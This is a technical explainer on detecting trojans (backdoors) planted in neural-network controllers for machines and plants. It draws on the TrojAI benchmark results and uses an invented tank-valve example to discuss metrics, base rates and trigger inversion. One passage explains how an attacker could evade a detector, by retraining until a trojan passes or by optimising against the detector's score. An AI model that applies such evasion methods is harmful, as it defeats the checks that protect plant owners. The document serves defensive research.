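# Detecting trojans in control policies with continuous states and actions

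## Learned controllers, trojans and what an inspector can examine

A control policy, or controller, is a function that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine or an industrial plant. An engineer can read a simple controller, such as a thermostat's, line by line, but nobody can read a neural network that way. Someone with access to the network's training or to the finished file can plant a trojan, often called a backdoor in the literature, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen input condition, the trigger, appears. A trojaned controller runs its plant normally during acceptance tests and issues harmful commands when the trigger appears, possibly months later.

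Researchers have studied trojans mostly in networks that do not control machines, such as image classifiers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the test team for TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, built 19,264 networks for detectors to examine. About half contained trojans. Only 240 of the 19,264 were controllers with continuous readings and commands, and these drove simulated wheeled robots in an environment named Modified Safety Gymnasium. The rest labelled images, processed text, sorted malware or steered agents around grid worlds.

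### The closed loop

At each time step the plant is in some state s, meaning everything about it that determines what can happen next. Sensors convert part of that state into an observation o, a list of numbers. The controller computes an action a = π(o), where π is the policy, and the plant moves to a new state that depends on both s and a. This cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second. It is called a closed loop because each action changes what the controller observes next. One run of the loop from a starting state is a rollout.

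Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The training algorithm runs many rollouts, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores each step. The total reward over one rollout is the return. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that commands followed by high reward become more likely. Imitation is more direct. Engineers record the readings an existing controller or human operator received and the commands it gave, then fit a network to reproduce those pairs. With either method, nobody writes down what the network should do at a given reading. The training data cover some readings densely and others not at all, and where data are missing, the command is whatever the fitted weights happen to produce.

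This section and later ones use an invented example, including its numbers, in which a controller operates the inlet valve of a tank. The controller receives six readings, each scaled from 0 to 1: liquid level, inflow, outflow, liquid temperature, supply pressure and outdoor temperature. It returns one command, the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). A clean version holds the level near 0.5. The trojaned version gives the same commands except when liquid temperature is between 0.62 and 0.64, supply pressure is between 0.30 and 0.32, and outdoor temperature is between 0.71 and 0.73, all at the same time. It then opens the valve fully, whatever the liquid level.

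If a fully open valve raises the level by 0.005 a second, a tank that starts at 0.5 overflows after 100 seconds. But the inflow is cold, and if it moves the liquid temperature out of its band after ten seconds, the normal commands return with the level at 0.55 and nothing spills. The harm therefore depends on the plant as much as on the network. A single wrong output is the whole failure in an image classifier, but it may not matter in a closed loop, where a long run of slightly wrong outputs may still cause harm.

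### What makes a controller trojaned

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) defines a backdoor in a way that fits any network. A test V returns 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. The model behaves like a benign one when V(x) = 0 and produces the attacker's chosen output when V(x) = 1. The trigger region is the set of inputs for which V(x) = 1. For the tank, V checks the three bands.

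Continuous commands need tolerances as well, since a network will hardly ever output exactly 1. Write π for the clean controller, π′ for the suspect one, T for the trigger region and g for the attacker's target behaviour, a rule that assigns a command to each observation (for the tank, simply g(o) = 1). Then π′ is a trojaned version of π if

- ‖π′(o) − π(o)‖ ≤ ε₁ for ordinary observations o outside T, and
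- ‖π′(o) − g(o)‖ ≤ ε₂ for observations o inside T,

where g differs from π inside T by much more than either tolerance. The double bars stand for the largest difference in any single command. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, use this same distance to score how well a trojan hits its target, averaged over triggered states. *Angel or Demon* (2026) sets a cut-off instead, with a tolerance of 0.1 for a simulated walking robot and 0.05 for its other tasks.

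On ordinary inputs, published definitions are usually looser than this one. Rathbun and colleagues require only that the trojaned policy earn about the same return as a clean one. Two controllers can earn similar returns with quite different commands. For example, one might make small valve adjustments constantly while the other makes larger ones rarely. An inspector who compares commands will therefore find many differences unrelated to a trojan. The inspector also lacks the clean policy π. In this definition, π is a policy that the same algorithm produces from untampered training, and the buyer of a finished controller has no copy of it.

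Poor training can also look like a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a network that consistently gets one kind of input wrong may be trojaned or may just be poorly trained. Adversarial examples can be mistaken for trojans too. They are inputs found by optimisation after training, and they cause errors nobody planted. If the tank controller opens the valve fully at zero supply pressure because no training rollout ever included that condition, the controller is dangerous but not trojaned. A table of inputs and outputs doesn't show how the behaviour arose, so it can't distinguish this fault from a trojan, though the difference may not matter much to a buyer deciding whether to install the controller.

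### TrojDRL, the first demonstration

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first trojans planted during the training of deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks. Later papers still borrow the paper's set-up. The agents played six Atari games, observing screen images and choosing actions from a short discrete list. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner. In the targeted version, the attacker altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), and the agents took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

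The results for the game Breakout show how hard such a trojan is to notice. Without the patch on screen, the trojaned agents lasted 621 to 741 game states on average before losing a life, against 613 for a normally trained agent, so a tester who never showed them the patch would have had no reason to reject them. With the patch, they lasted 20 to 26 states, against 723 for the normal agent.

Kiourti and colleagues also require that a clean policy earn about the same return whether or not the trigger is present, which the two-line definition above does not. This requirement rules out conditions that would disrupt any controller. For example, a burst supply pipe is not a trigger, because it makes every tank controller fail.

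They had not tried continuous commands, but thought trojans would probably work there too. They expected these trojans to need entirely new defences, since every defence then known relied on discrete outputs. An inspector can check, label by label, whether some small change to the input forces a classifier to give that label, but a valve command has no such list to work through. They were right that trojans could work with continuous commands. Rathbun and colleagues have since trained them into policies with continuous actions in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and have also carried trojans over from simulation to a real mobile robot.

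### In-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers

The TrojDRL patch never appears in an unaltered game. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, named the opposite case an in-distribution trigger. Such a trigger is native to the data the model trains and later runs on, so it needs no altered sensor data.

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, explain why in-distribution triggers make the attacker's job easier at deployment. An out-of-distribution trigger is easy to hide and easy for a network to learn, but to present it reliably the attacker has to change the data between the sensor and the network, and few systems allow that access. An in-distribution trigger only requires the right physical circumstances. In the tank example, an attacker who can throttle the supply line could wait for a hot day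 and complete the trigger without altering the sensor data.

This convenience has drawbacks for the attacker. The trigger may occur by chance during acceptance tests, or in service before the attacker wants it to. Training can also be harder. In one grid world with an artificial trigger, 53.8% of Ashcraft and colleagues' trojaned agents learned the planted behaviour reliably, compared with 13.4% in a related grid world where the trigger was a natural arrangement of obstacles. This should give operators of physical plant little reassurance, because 239 of 240 attempts succeeded with the continuous simulated robots.

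Some formal definitions exclude in-distribution triggers. Rathbun and colleagues require triggered states to be disjoint from ordinary ones, which rules out the tank's trigger because all its readings can occur on an ordinary day. A detector that flags only readings outside the normal range would miss this trigger for the same reason.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) adds a practical limit on the attacker, who in a real system can manipulate only part of what the policy observes. That suggests listing the readings an outsider could influence and searching those first. Searching only those would be unsafe, because an attacker can also wait for a reading that nobody can influence, such as outdoor temperature, to reach the value that triggers the trojan.

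The boundary between the two kinds of trigger is also less clear than their names imply. Any exact combination of continuous readings has probability zero, so the useful measure is how often the plant's readings fall within a band of values. If all six tank readings varied evenly and independently, they would fall within the three bands, each 0.02 wide, in 0.02³ of all observations, or eight in a million. Real readings don't vary evenly or independently. Hot days warm the liquid, for example, so the plant might enter the trigger region far more often than that, or never. Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the term rigorously, and it is even harder to apply to a trigger that unfolds over time, since each reading may be normal even when the sequence is not.

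### Is it trojaned, and is it active now?

In the literature, "trojan detection" refers to two tasks. One is to give a single verdict on a whole controller, normally before it goes into service. *DeBackdoor* (2025) aims to do this for image classifiers. The defender receives a model from an untrusted third party and must decide whether it is clean before it enters a safety-critical system.

The other task is to detect a trojan as it is being triggered. *BaDExpert* (2023), also for classifiers, seeks a function that takes a single input and returns 1 if that input is setting off a trojan and 0 if it is clean. The theoretical paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) frames the same problem as a game. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the trojaned function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it has.

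Success at one job does not transfer to the other. A controller can contain a trojan even if its monitor has stayed quiet for a year, because the trigger may not have come up yet. Inspection beforehand can miss a trojan too; Reese and colleagues concede that false negatives are always possible. A monitor also needs a much lower false alarm rate than an inspection does. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean controllers deprives a buyer of one sound product in twenty, which is tolerable. A monitor that checks the tank once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean seconds raises about 86 false alarms a day, and the staff will soon ignore it. The monitor also has less time to work, at most 100 seconds for the tank, whereas an inspector can spend a week on a controller.

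### Four kinds of access

The methods an inspector can use depend on what the vendor and the plant's owner provide. With the weights, the inspector can compute everything the network does, including how the command changes when any reading changes slightly. With a simulator, the inspector can run the controller in a closed loop and observe how the plant responds. Some vendors supply only a sealed program, so the inspector can only send it readings and record the commands. *DeBackdoor* assumes this kind of access, with an executable and a few clean samples. Operating logs record what the real plant and controller have already done, so they contain evidence of a trojan only if its trigger has occurred.

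| Method | What the inspector does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Looks for statistical oddities in the network's parameters | Weights, and usually similar networks already known to be clean or trojaned |
| Activation analysis | Compares the values that the network's internal units take for different inputs | Weights and sample readings |
| Trigger inversion | Reconstructs a trigger by optimising over inputs until the network misbehaves | Weights; a slower search works with queries |
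| Falsification | Searches for a rollout that violates a stated safety requirement | Queries and a simulator |
| Reachability analysis | Computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter from given starting states | Weights and a mathematical model of the plant |
| Comparison with a reference controller | Sets the commands beside those of a trusted classical controller for the same plant | Queries or logs; a simulator to compare whole rollouts |
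| Surrogate model | Fits a simpler, readable model to the controller's commands | Queries or logs |
| Runtime monitoring | Watches for departures from normal operation | Logs to establish what is normal, then live readings |

The source of an inspector's materials also matters. In the attack that Rathbun and colleagues studied, the attacker develops the simulator on which the victim trains. An inspector who tests with the vendor's simulator may therefore be trusting the software that introduced the trojan, so an independent simulator is worth the expense. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) shows on Atari agents that an attacker can also insert a trojan after training, by editing the weights of a finished network before it reaches the user. Clean training records therefore don't rule out a trojan, and the copy to inspect is the one that will run the plant.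 The paper also shows that a tampered software library can reinsert a trojan each time the owner retrains with it.

Inspectors usually lack the training data, so they cannot use methods that search it for poisoned samples. *CBD* (2023), a detector for image classifiers, assumes that the defender has a small set of clean samples but no trustworthy model for the same task, because a defender who had one would simply use it. That reasoning is weaker for controllers. Many plants ran for years on a classical controller before anyone proposed a neural network, and the owner may want the network because it saves energy or reacts faster. In that case, the old controller performs worse but is still available as a reference.

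## What a reported detection rate measures

A detector usually gives each controller a score, such as an estimated probability that it contains a trojan, and flags the controllers that score above a threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of trojaned controllers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean ones it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags every controller has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

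### AUC and cross-entropy

Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates, so the two rates describe a detector at only one threshold. The AUC covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned controller scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three trojaned controllers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The trojaned controller scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

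A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the single threshold someone must use to accept or reject a controller. If clean and trojaned scores follow normal distributions with the same variance, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches about 75% of trojans at a 5% false-alarm rate and only 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Cross-entropy grades the probabilities themselves. Let y be 1 for a trojaned controller and 0 for a clean one, and let p be the detector's estimate of the probability that the controller is trojaned. The penalty for one controller is

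−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

and the cross-entropy is the average penalty. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69. Confident mistakes dominate the average. A clean controller rated at 0.9 adds a penalty of 2.3, while one rated at 0.999999 adds 13.8, although an inspector would reject the controller in both cases.

IARPA's TrojAI programme initially used cross-entropy as its main measure. Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent significant time adjusting those probabilities, and soon learned to clip them, for example at 0.99, to avoid the heaviest penalties for confident wrong answers. Clipping improves the cross-entropy but doesn't detect any more trojans. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

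AUC and cross-entropy can rank detectors differently. In Randomized LavaWorld, a grid-world round, one team's six detectors averaged an AUC of 0.999 with a cross-entropy of 0.448. Another team's detector had a lower AUC, 0.961, but a better cross-entropy, 0.356.

### Controllers, rollouts and time steps

A rate also depends on what the testers count. TrojAI counted controllers, with one verdict for each. Testers may count rollouts if they run the closed loop, or time steps if they use a runtime monitor. Converting between these units can change a rate greatly. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of clean time steps, and its errors are independent, about 63% of clean 1,000-step rollouts will contain at least one false alarm.

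A detection rate of 50% per rollout doesn't determine how many trojaned controllers the detector can catch. It might catch half of the rollouts of every trojaned controller, in which case ten triggered rollouts of each would expose 99.9% of the controllers. Or it might catch every rollout of half the controllers and none from the rest, in which case extra rollouts wouldn't help. Testing 80 controllers for 100 rollouts each yields 8,000 results but samples only 80 controllers.

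### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Contracted research teams wrote the detectors. A separate test team, which included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained clean and trojaned networks and scored the detectors on them. The work ran in rounds, each with its own kind of network and trigger.

For a typical round, the test team divided its networks into three sets. It published the training set with labels showing which networks were trojaned. It withheld the test set, which determined the official scores, and a further holdout set. Participating teams sent NIST their detectors as containers, files that hold a program and all the software it needs, and NIST ran them on machines without network access. Reese and colleagues explain that this kept people from studying the test networks by hand, because the programme's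 goal was automated detection. The scores therefore don't show what an engineer could find with a week and a good simulator. Time limits also affected some results. In one round on image networks, detectors had ten minutes per network, but several existing methods needed 50 hours on average.

Withholding the test set made overfitting harder but didn't prevent it. Teams could submit about twice a day, see the new score and keep any change that improved it. According to NIST's *Results*, the leaderboard's summary table lists only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. The best of many scores on the same networks tends to overstate how well a detector would do on new ones. The holdout set let the test team check for this.

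### The Modified Safety Gymnasium controllers

TrojAI's one test with continuous readings and commands used a small simulated car, in a set-up that Ashcraft and colleagues describe in detail. The car has two front wheels with separate motors and a free-rolling rear wheel. It has to reach a green circle and stay out of a red one. Several teal blocks move at random, and the car can push them, but this slows it down. A simulated lidar, which measures distances all round the car, gives the direction and distance of the circles and blocks on separate channels.

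Touching the green circle earns a bonus and touching the red one incurs a penalty. Either ends the rollout. A smaller reward guides the car at each step:

R = (d_goal − d′_goal) − ½α(d_hazard − d′_hazard).

Here d is the car's distance now from the green goal or the red hazard, and d′ is the distance one step later if the car keeps its current velocity. Moving towards the goal makes the first bracket positive. The weight α is 0 when the hazard is more than one unit away and rises to 1 as the car reaches it, so approaching the hazard reduces the reward only within that distance.

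The trigger consists of two blocks that stay 0.5 units from the car at fixed angles to its heading, for example one on each side. Ashcraft and colleagues drew the angles at random for each trigger, with at least 30 degrees between the blocks. Because the blocks move with the car, the same few lidar readings stay almost constant while the trigger lasts. In training rollouts with the trigger, the reward swapped the goal and the hazard, which taught the controller to drive into the red circle. Half the controllers trained with two blocks in the scene and half with four, where the extra two were distractions that the researchers expected to make the trojan harder to learn.

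The networks are tiny by current standards, with two or three hidden layers of 181 or 256 units, and they keep no memory of earlier readings. The width of 181 was chosen to roughly halve the number of connections between two hidden layers, to 32,761. Ashcraft and colleagues trained ten clean and ten trojaned controllers for each of the four combinations of depth and width, 80 in all.

| Controllers | Reached the goal, no trigger | Drove into the hazard, trigger present | Average return, no trigger |
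|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 3–4% | 31–33 |
| Trojaned | 98% | 98% | 31 |

An acceptance test of 100 ordinary rollouts would not reliably separate 98% from 99%. In the larger batch, training succeeded in 239 of 240 attempts, where success meant that the controller drove into the hazard in at least 95% of triggered rollouts. All 240 controllers reached the goal in at least 95% of rollouts without the trigger.

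The rounds favour trojans that work well. The description of a release of leftover models from NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists low accuracy and low attack success among the reasons for leaving models out. This filter can hardly have affected the October 2024 round, because so few car controllers failed to learn the trojan, but it does make TrojAI less informative about trojans that fire only some of the time. Those trojans still matter, since a valve controller that misbehaves in 60% of triggered rollouts would worry its owner.

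Ashcraft and colleagues call all their environments toy problems. The car has no sensor noise apart from the wandering blocks, and no operator to notice it heading for the wrong circle.

### What the detectors scored

Scores for the car are public. The table gives the averages that Reese and colleagues published for the later reinforcement-learning rounds. These averages include only detectors that met a qualifying threshold. In the earlier LavaWorld round, which used a simpler grid world, individual teams reported AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00.

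| Round | Type of control | Test controllers | Qualifying detectors | Mean AUC | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | Discrete, grid world | 296 | 19 from 5 teams | 0.989 | 0.300 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | Discrete, grid world | 48 | 17 from 5 teams | 0.947 | 0.391 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | Continuous, simulated car | 80 | 8 from 4 teams | 0.950 | 0.294 |

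The best detector for the car had an AUC of 0.999. Two other teams reached 0.983 and 0.960, and the fourth team's five detectors averaged 0.932, which lowered the overall mean. These detectors evidently worked despite the continuous commands, contrary to what Kiourti and colleagues expected, because they learn from labelled examples of trojaned networks and don't need a list of possible outputs.

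None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, and the test was too small to measure a low one. If 40 of the 80 test controllers were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 7%.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, was roughly 90% across the eight detectors. It was lower for deeper networks (84% with three hidden layers, 95% with two) but higher for wider ones (94% for wide networks, 85% for narrow). Size alone can't explain both differences, because extra depth and extra width both add parameters. Accuracy also seemed to depend on the position of the second block, at 95% for some placements and 82% for others. Controllers with the highest success rates, which a buyer would naturally choose, were harder to classify.

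The uncertainty in these differences is larger than the published margins of error. Those margins, about two to five percentage points, match what the standard formula gives for 640 independent verdicts. But the verdicts were not independent, because eight detectors judged the same 80 controllers, and five of the detectors came from one team. One unusual controller could therefore produce eight wrong verdicts.

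### Detectors tuned to one set of models

NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) provided every team in the car round with a public set of training controllers for the same car, a known percentage of them trojaned. A team could fit its detector to 80 labelled examples that closely resembled the test controllers. The owner of a chemical plant has one controller from one vendor and no labelled examples to fit a detector to.

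An owner could in principle build such a detector, but would need a simulator of the plant and would have to train dozens of controllers, some with trojans. The owner would also have to guess what sort of trojan to insert. A detector trained on trojans that depend on two blocks around a car might miss a vendor's trojan that depends on a slow drift in temperature. Accuracy also depends on the number of training examples. For one image-network detector, Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in training models.

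The test team measured how narrow some detectors were by running the submissions to each of three successive image-classifier rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detectors for the third round did well on that round and poorly on both earlier ones. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round, and some of its last submissions did well on two rounds and reasonably well on the other. Since all three rounds used image classifiers, the detectors that did poorly were failing on networks fairly similar to those they had been built for. A detector built for the car might not even accept the tank controller as input.

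One encouraging result for controllers comes from a detector that measures how strongly small changes in each reading affect a controller's output. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and, without retuning, 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld. One trigger was artificial and the other natural, but the two grid worlds give the agent the same kind of observation and nearly the same task. Moving a detector from the car to a tank would be a much larger change. NIST cautions that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detection algorithm's general quality.

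### Clean controllers with accidental weaknesses

Some clean networks learn shortcuts that behave very much like trojans, though nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can use it as a trigger. A detector that searches for these shortcuts will flag the network, and the benchmark will count that as a false alarm.

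This problem was large enough in TrojAI that some teams built separate tools for it. One tool, Ex-Ray, checks whether a suspected trigger in an image classifier only reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes. For example, if the trigger turns a picture of Alex into a picture of Brian by adding Brian's nose, it is natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%. The check has no obvious counterpart for a valve command, which varies smoothly and has no classes to compare.

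The test team also tried to keep accidental weaknesses out of its clean networks by training them to high accuracy and making them as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable. This makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but it probably makes the false-alarm rate lower than a buyer would see, because a vendor's clean controller may have been trained in a hurry on patchy data. A benchmark would count flagging the tank controller with the zero-pressure fault as a false alarm, so it may make sense to keep two counts, one for controllers with planted trojans and one for controllers that are unsafe for any reason.

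### Attackers who know the detector

Ashcraft and colleagues planted the car's trojans by changing the reward in some training rollouts. The procedure includes no step to make the trojans hard to detect. A real attacker might know which detector the buyer plans to use, especially if the detector's code is public. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses that knowledge to evade the detector.

The simplest way for an attacker with a copy of the detector to evade it is to train trojaned controllers until one passes, then deliver that one. Suppose the detector catches 90% of a certain kind of trojaned controller. If each controller has an independent 10% chance of passing, the attacker needs ten attempts on average, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance of success. Training succeeded almost every time for the car, so 22 attempts would not be much of an obstacle. The 90% detection rate would still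 be correct for trojaned controllers in general, but the detector would be useless against this attacker.

A more capable attacker can train the network directly to evade the detector, by minimising the sum of the error on the normal task, the error on the planted behaviour and the detector's score. If the detector's score changes smoothly with the network's weights, the attacker can lower it by gradient descent, as ordinary training does with the task error.

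Researchers within TrojAI showed that trojans can evade some detectors for image networks. Their method, GRASP, changes how the network's output varies around inputs that contain the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evades detectors that reconstruct triggers by following gradients, and that the trojan remains effective. They also warn that attackers can alter weight patterns to evade detectors that examine weights. Detector performance also depends on the choice of trojan, even without a fully adaptive attack. While preparing a malware round, the test team tried an existing detector that had an AUC of 0.87 over all attacks but only 0.62 against the hardest one.

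In an adaptive evaluation, testers finalize the detector and give it, including its threshold, to attackers, who build new trojaned controllers to evade it. These controllers must still perform normally without the trigger and misbehave reliably with it. The testers report the detection rate on them alongside the rate from the ordinary evaluation. A large drop between the two rates shows a real weakness, but a small drop is harder to interpret because it may only mean that the attackers ran out of time or ideas.

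A detector would be harder to evade if it were kept secret or trained on examples that nobody else has. But an attacker can build a similar detector from the published literature and practise evading that.

### When trojans are rare

Half the models in TrojAI contain trojans, but the proportion among the industrial controllers that companies buy is presumably much lower. If so, a flagged controller is less likely to contain a trojan than a flagged TrojAI model, even if the detector's error rates are the same for both.

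If one controller in 1,000 is trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned controllers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will mostly flag clean ones. Among 100,000 controllers, it would flag 90 of the 100 trojaned ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 1.8% of the flagged controllers would be trojaned. With TrojAI's even split of trojaned and clean models, that figure would be about 95%.

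A flag still raises the chance of a trojan from 0.1% to 1.8%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.01%. Nearly all flagged controllers will be clean, so a flag is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a reason to reject. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of one in 1,000. If the owner already has grounds to suspect a vendor and puts the chance at one in 20, a flag raises it to 49%.

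When trojans are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate makes flags more reliable than catching the last few trojans does, by a wide margin. If one controller in 1,000 is trojaned and the false-alarm rate is 5%, 98% of flags would be wrong even with perfect detection. For half the flags to be right at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Testers would need thousands of clean controllers to confirm a rate that low, but the car round had 80 test controllers in total.

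Running a second detector is an easier way to reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, a controller that both flag has about a 24% chance of being trojaned. The real figure is likely to be lower, because both detectors may well flag a clean controller that was badly trained.

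## Reconstructing a trigger from a controller with continuous inputs

Trigger inversion searches for an input condition that makes a network misbehave. If it finds one that looks planted rather than accidental, the network is probably trojaned. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, although it needs a lot of computing. Most versions derive from Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers.

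### Neural Cleanse

In a trojaned classifier, the trigger sends almost any image to the attacker's chosen class, so a small change is enough to reach that class from anywhere. Neural Cleanse looks for such a class. It takes each class y in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends all the sample images to y. A mask m marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern t holds their new values. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, write the search as

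min over m, t of L(M((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + r.

Here x is a clean image, M is the classifier, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The loss L is small when M assigns the patched image to y, and r stands for limits on the trigger, mainly on its size.

Suppose a network with ten classes needs a patch of 60 to 90 pixels for nine of them and only 9 pixels for the tenth. The tenth class is an outlier, so the inspector flags the network. The inspector doesn't need a clean network for comparison, because the other nine classes show how large a patch this network normally needs.

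### Why it fails on controllers

A continuous controller has no classes to go through. An inspector could divide the valve's range into ten levels and treat each as a class, but doing this for a controller with eight commands would give 100 million combinations to test. The outlier test would also be less reliable, because neighbouring levels need similar patches and so provide little evidence of what is normal for the network.

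Whether a valve opening is wrong also depends on how full the tank is. Fully opening the valve is correct when the tank is nearly empty, whereas labeling a photograph of a truck "cow" is always a mistake.

Patch size is also hard to interpret when readings have different units, because it depends on how each reading is scaled. A 5-degree change in outdoor temperature counts as 0.10 if an engineer scales temperature over a range of 50 degrees, but only 0.05 if the range is 100 degrees. A search that penalises size therefore penalises the change less when the range is wider.

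*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, 2023) relies on the observation that a triggered agent's accumulated reward falls noticeably only after several time steps, so a search that examines one output at a time may miss the damage.

Neural Cleanse was unreliable even with discrete actions. Kiourti and colleagues tried it on their Breakout agents, treating the game's four actions as classes. On an agent that always took the same action when triggered, it found a pattern close to the real patch, which they thought a defender would have recognised by eye. On an agent that acted at random when triggered, it failed, returning a different pattern for each action, because the real trigger didn't reliably produce any single action.

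They also point out that nobody had demonstrated a defence against triggers that affect only some of a network's outputs. For the tank, a comparable trigger might open the valve only when the level is already above 0.5. The trigger would then work on some logged readings and not on others, so a search for one patch that works on all of them might return a different patch.

### The search problem for continuous commands

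An inspector can keep the mask and pattern, with sensor readings in place of pixels, and change what the search tries to achieve. Given N logged observations, the altered version of an observation o is

o′ = (1 − m) ⊙ o + m ⊙ t.

One option is to look for the largest change in command:

maximise (1/N) Σₖ ‖π(o′ₖ) − π(oₖ)‖ − λ Σᵢ mᵢ, with lᵢ ≤ tᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

The limits lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values that sensor i can report, and λ is the penalty for replacing one more reading. The total penalty depends on how many readings are replaced, so their units don't affect it. It favours triggers that use few readings, which makes a trigger spread over many sensors harder to find. During the search, each mᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1 so that gradients exist, and the inspector rounds it at the end.

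The other option is to look for the largest loss of return:

maximise G(π) − G(π; m, t) − λ Σᵢ mᵢ, within the same limits.

G(π) is the average return over ordinary rollouts, and G(π; m, t) is the average when the replacement applies at every step.

Separate limits on each sensor still allow combinations of readings that the plant could never produce, such as high inflow at zero supply pressure. Only an attacker who can alter sensor data could use these combinations as a trigger, so it makes sense to run the search both with and without them.

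The command objective has the simpler gradient. With a single command, the derivative of its first term with respect to tᵢ is the average over the logged observations of

mᵢ · s · ∂π/∂oᵢ, evaluated at o′,

where s is +1 if the replacement raised the command and −1 if it lowered it. One backward pass through the network gives this for every reading at once, without a simulator.

Differentiating the return objective directly means differentiating through every step of the closed loop. That requires a differentiable simulator, and over hundreds of steps the derivatives can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing. Sampling avoids the problem. The inspector draws replacements from a probability distribution with adjustable parameters θ, runs a rollout with each, and measures the loss of return D. The gradient is then

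∇θ E[D] = E[D ∇θ log pθ(m, t)],

which shifts probability towards the replacements that did the most damage. This works with any simulator but is noisy, so it needs many rollouts. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search with Monte Carlo tree search instead, a planning method that explores sequences of choices by sampling.

The return search takes much more computation than the command search. With 500 logged observations and 1,000 updates, the command search evaluates the network 500,000 times, which is quick for networks as small as the TrojAI car's. A return search with 200 updates, 50 rollouts per update and 1,000 steps per rollout takes 10 million simulator steps. This takes about 17 minutes if the simulator runs 10,000 steps a second, and more than a day if it runs 100.

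The command search takes less computation, but it will pick up a brief, harmless flutter of the valve and may miss a planted bias of 0.03 that slowly floods the tank. A reasonable compromise is to collect candidates with the command search, test each in rollouts, and run a shorter return search for slow damage.

### A trigger and an ordinary sensitivity in the tank

Suppose the inspector runs the command search on the trojaned tank controller. The search soon finds that the valve opens fully if the level reads 0.05. This is normal behavior rather than a trojan, even though the mask covers only one reading and the command changes a great deal. Any working controller fills an empty tank, so the search would find the same result on the clean version.

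The inspector therefore bars the search from replacing the level, at the risk of missing a trigger that includes it. Finding the planted trigger now depends on how sharply the network switches at the edges of the trigger's three bands. If the switch were perfectly sharp, the gradient elsewhere would not point toward the trigger. The search would then need a random starting pattern that happened to fall within all three bands, which has a probability of eight in a million.

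The outputs of trained networks usually change more gradually. If the valve begins to open within 0.05 of each band, the gradient can guide the search across a region 0.12 wide in each of the three readings. A random pattern falls inside this region with probability 0.12³, or about one in 580, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of 2,000 random starts will. From there the search climbs to a temperature of 0.63, a supply pressure of 0.31 and an outdoor temperature of 0.72. The penalty removes inflow and outflow from the mask because the valve opens without them.

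An inspector who treats the smallest mask as the most suspicious would now pick the wrong candidate, because the ordinary sensitivity uses one reading and the trojan uses three. Return is a better guide, but only if the inspector tests the candidates properly. Suppose a rollout lasts 300 seconds and earns one point for each second that the level is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Condition | How the inspector applies it | Return | Change |
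|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | – | 300 | – |
| Level at 0.05 | False reading throughout | 20 | −93% |
| Level at 0.05 | Real level at the start | 230 | −23% |
| The three trigger readings | False readings throughout | 20 | −93% |
| The three trigger readings | Real conditions at the start | 300 | 0% |
| The three trigger readings | Real conditions, held throughout | 20 | −93% |

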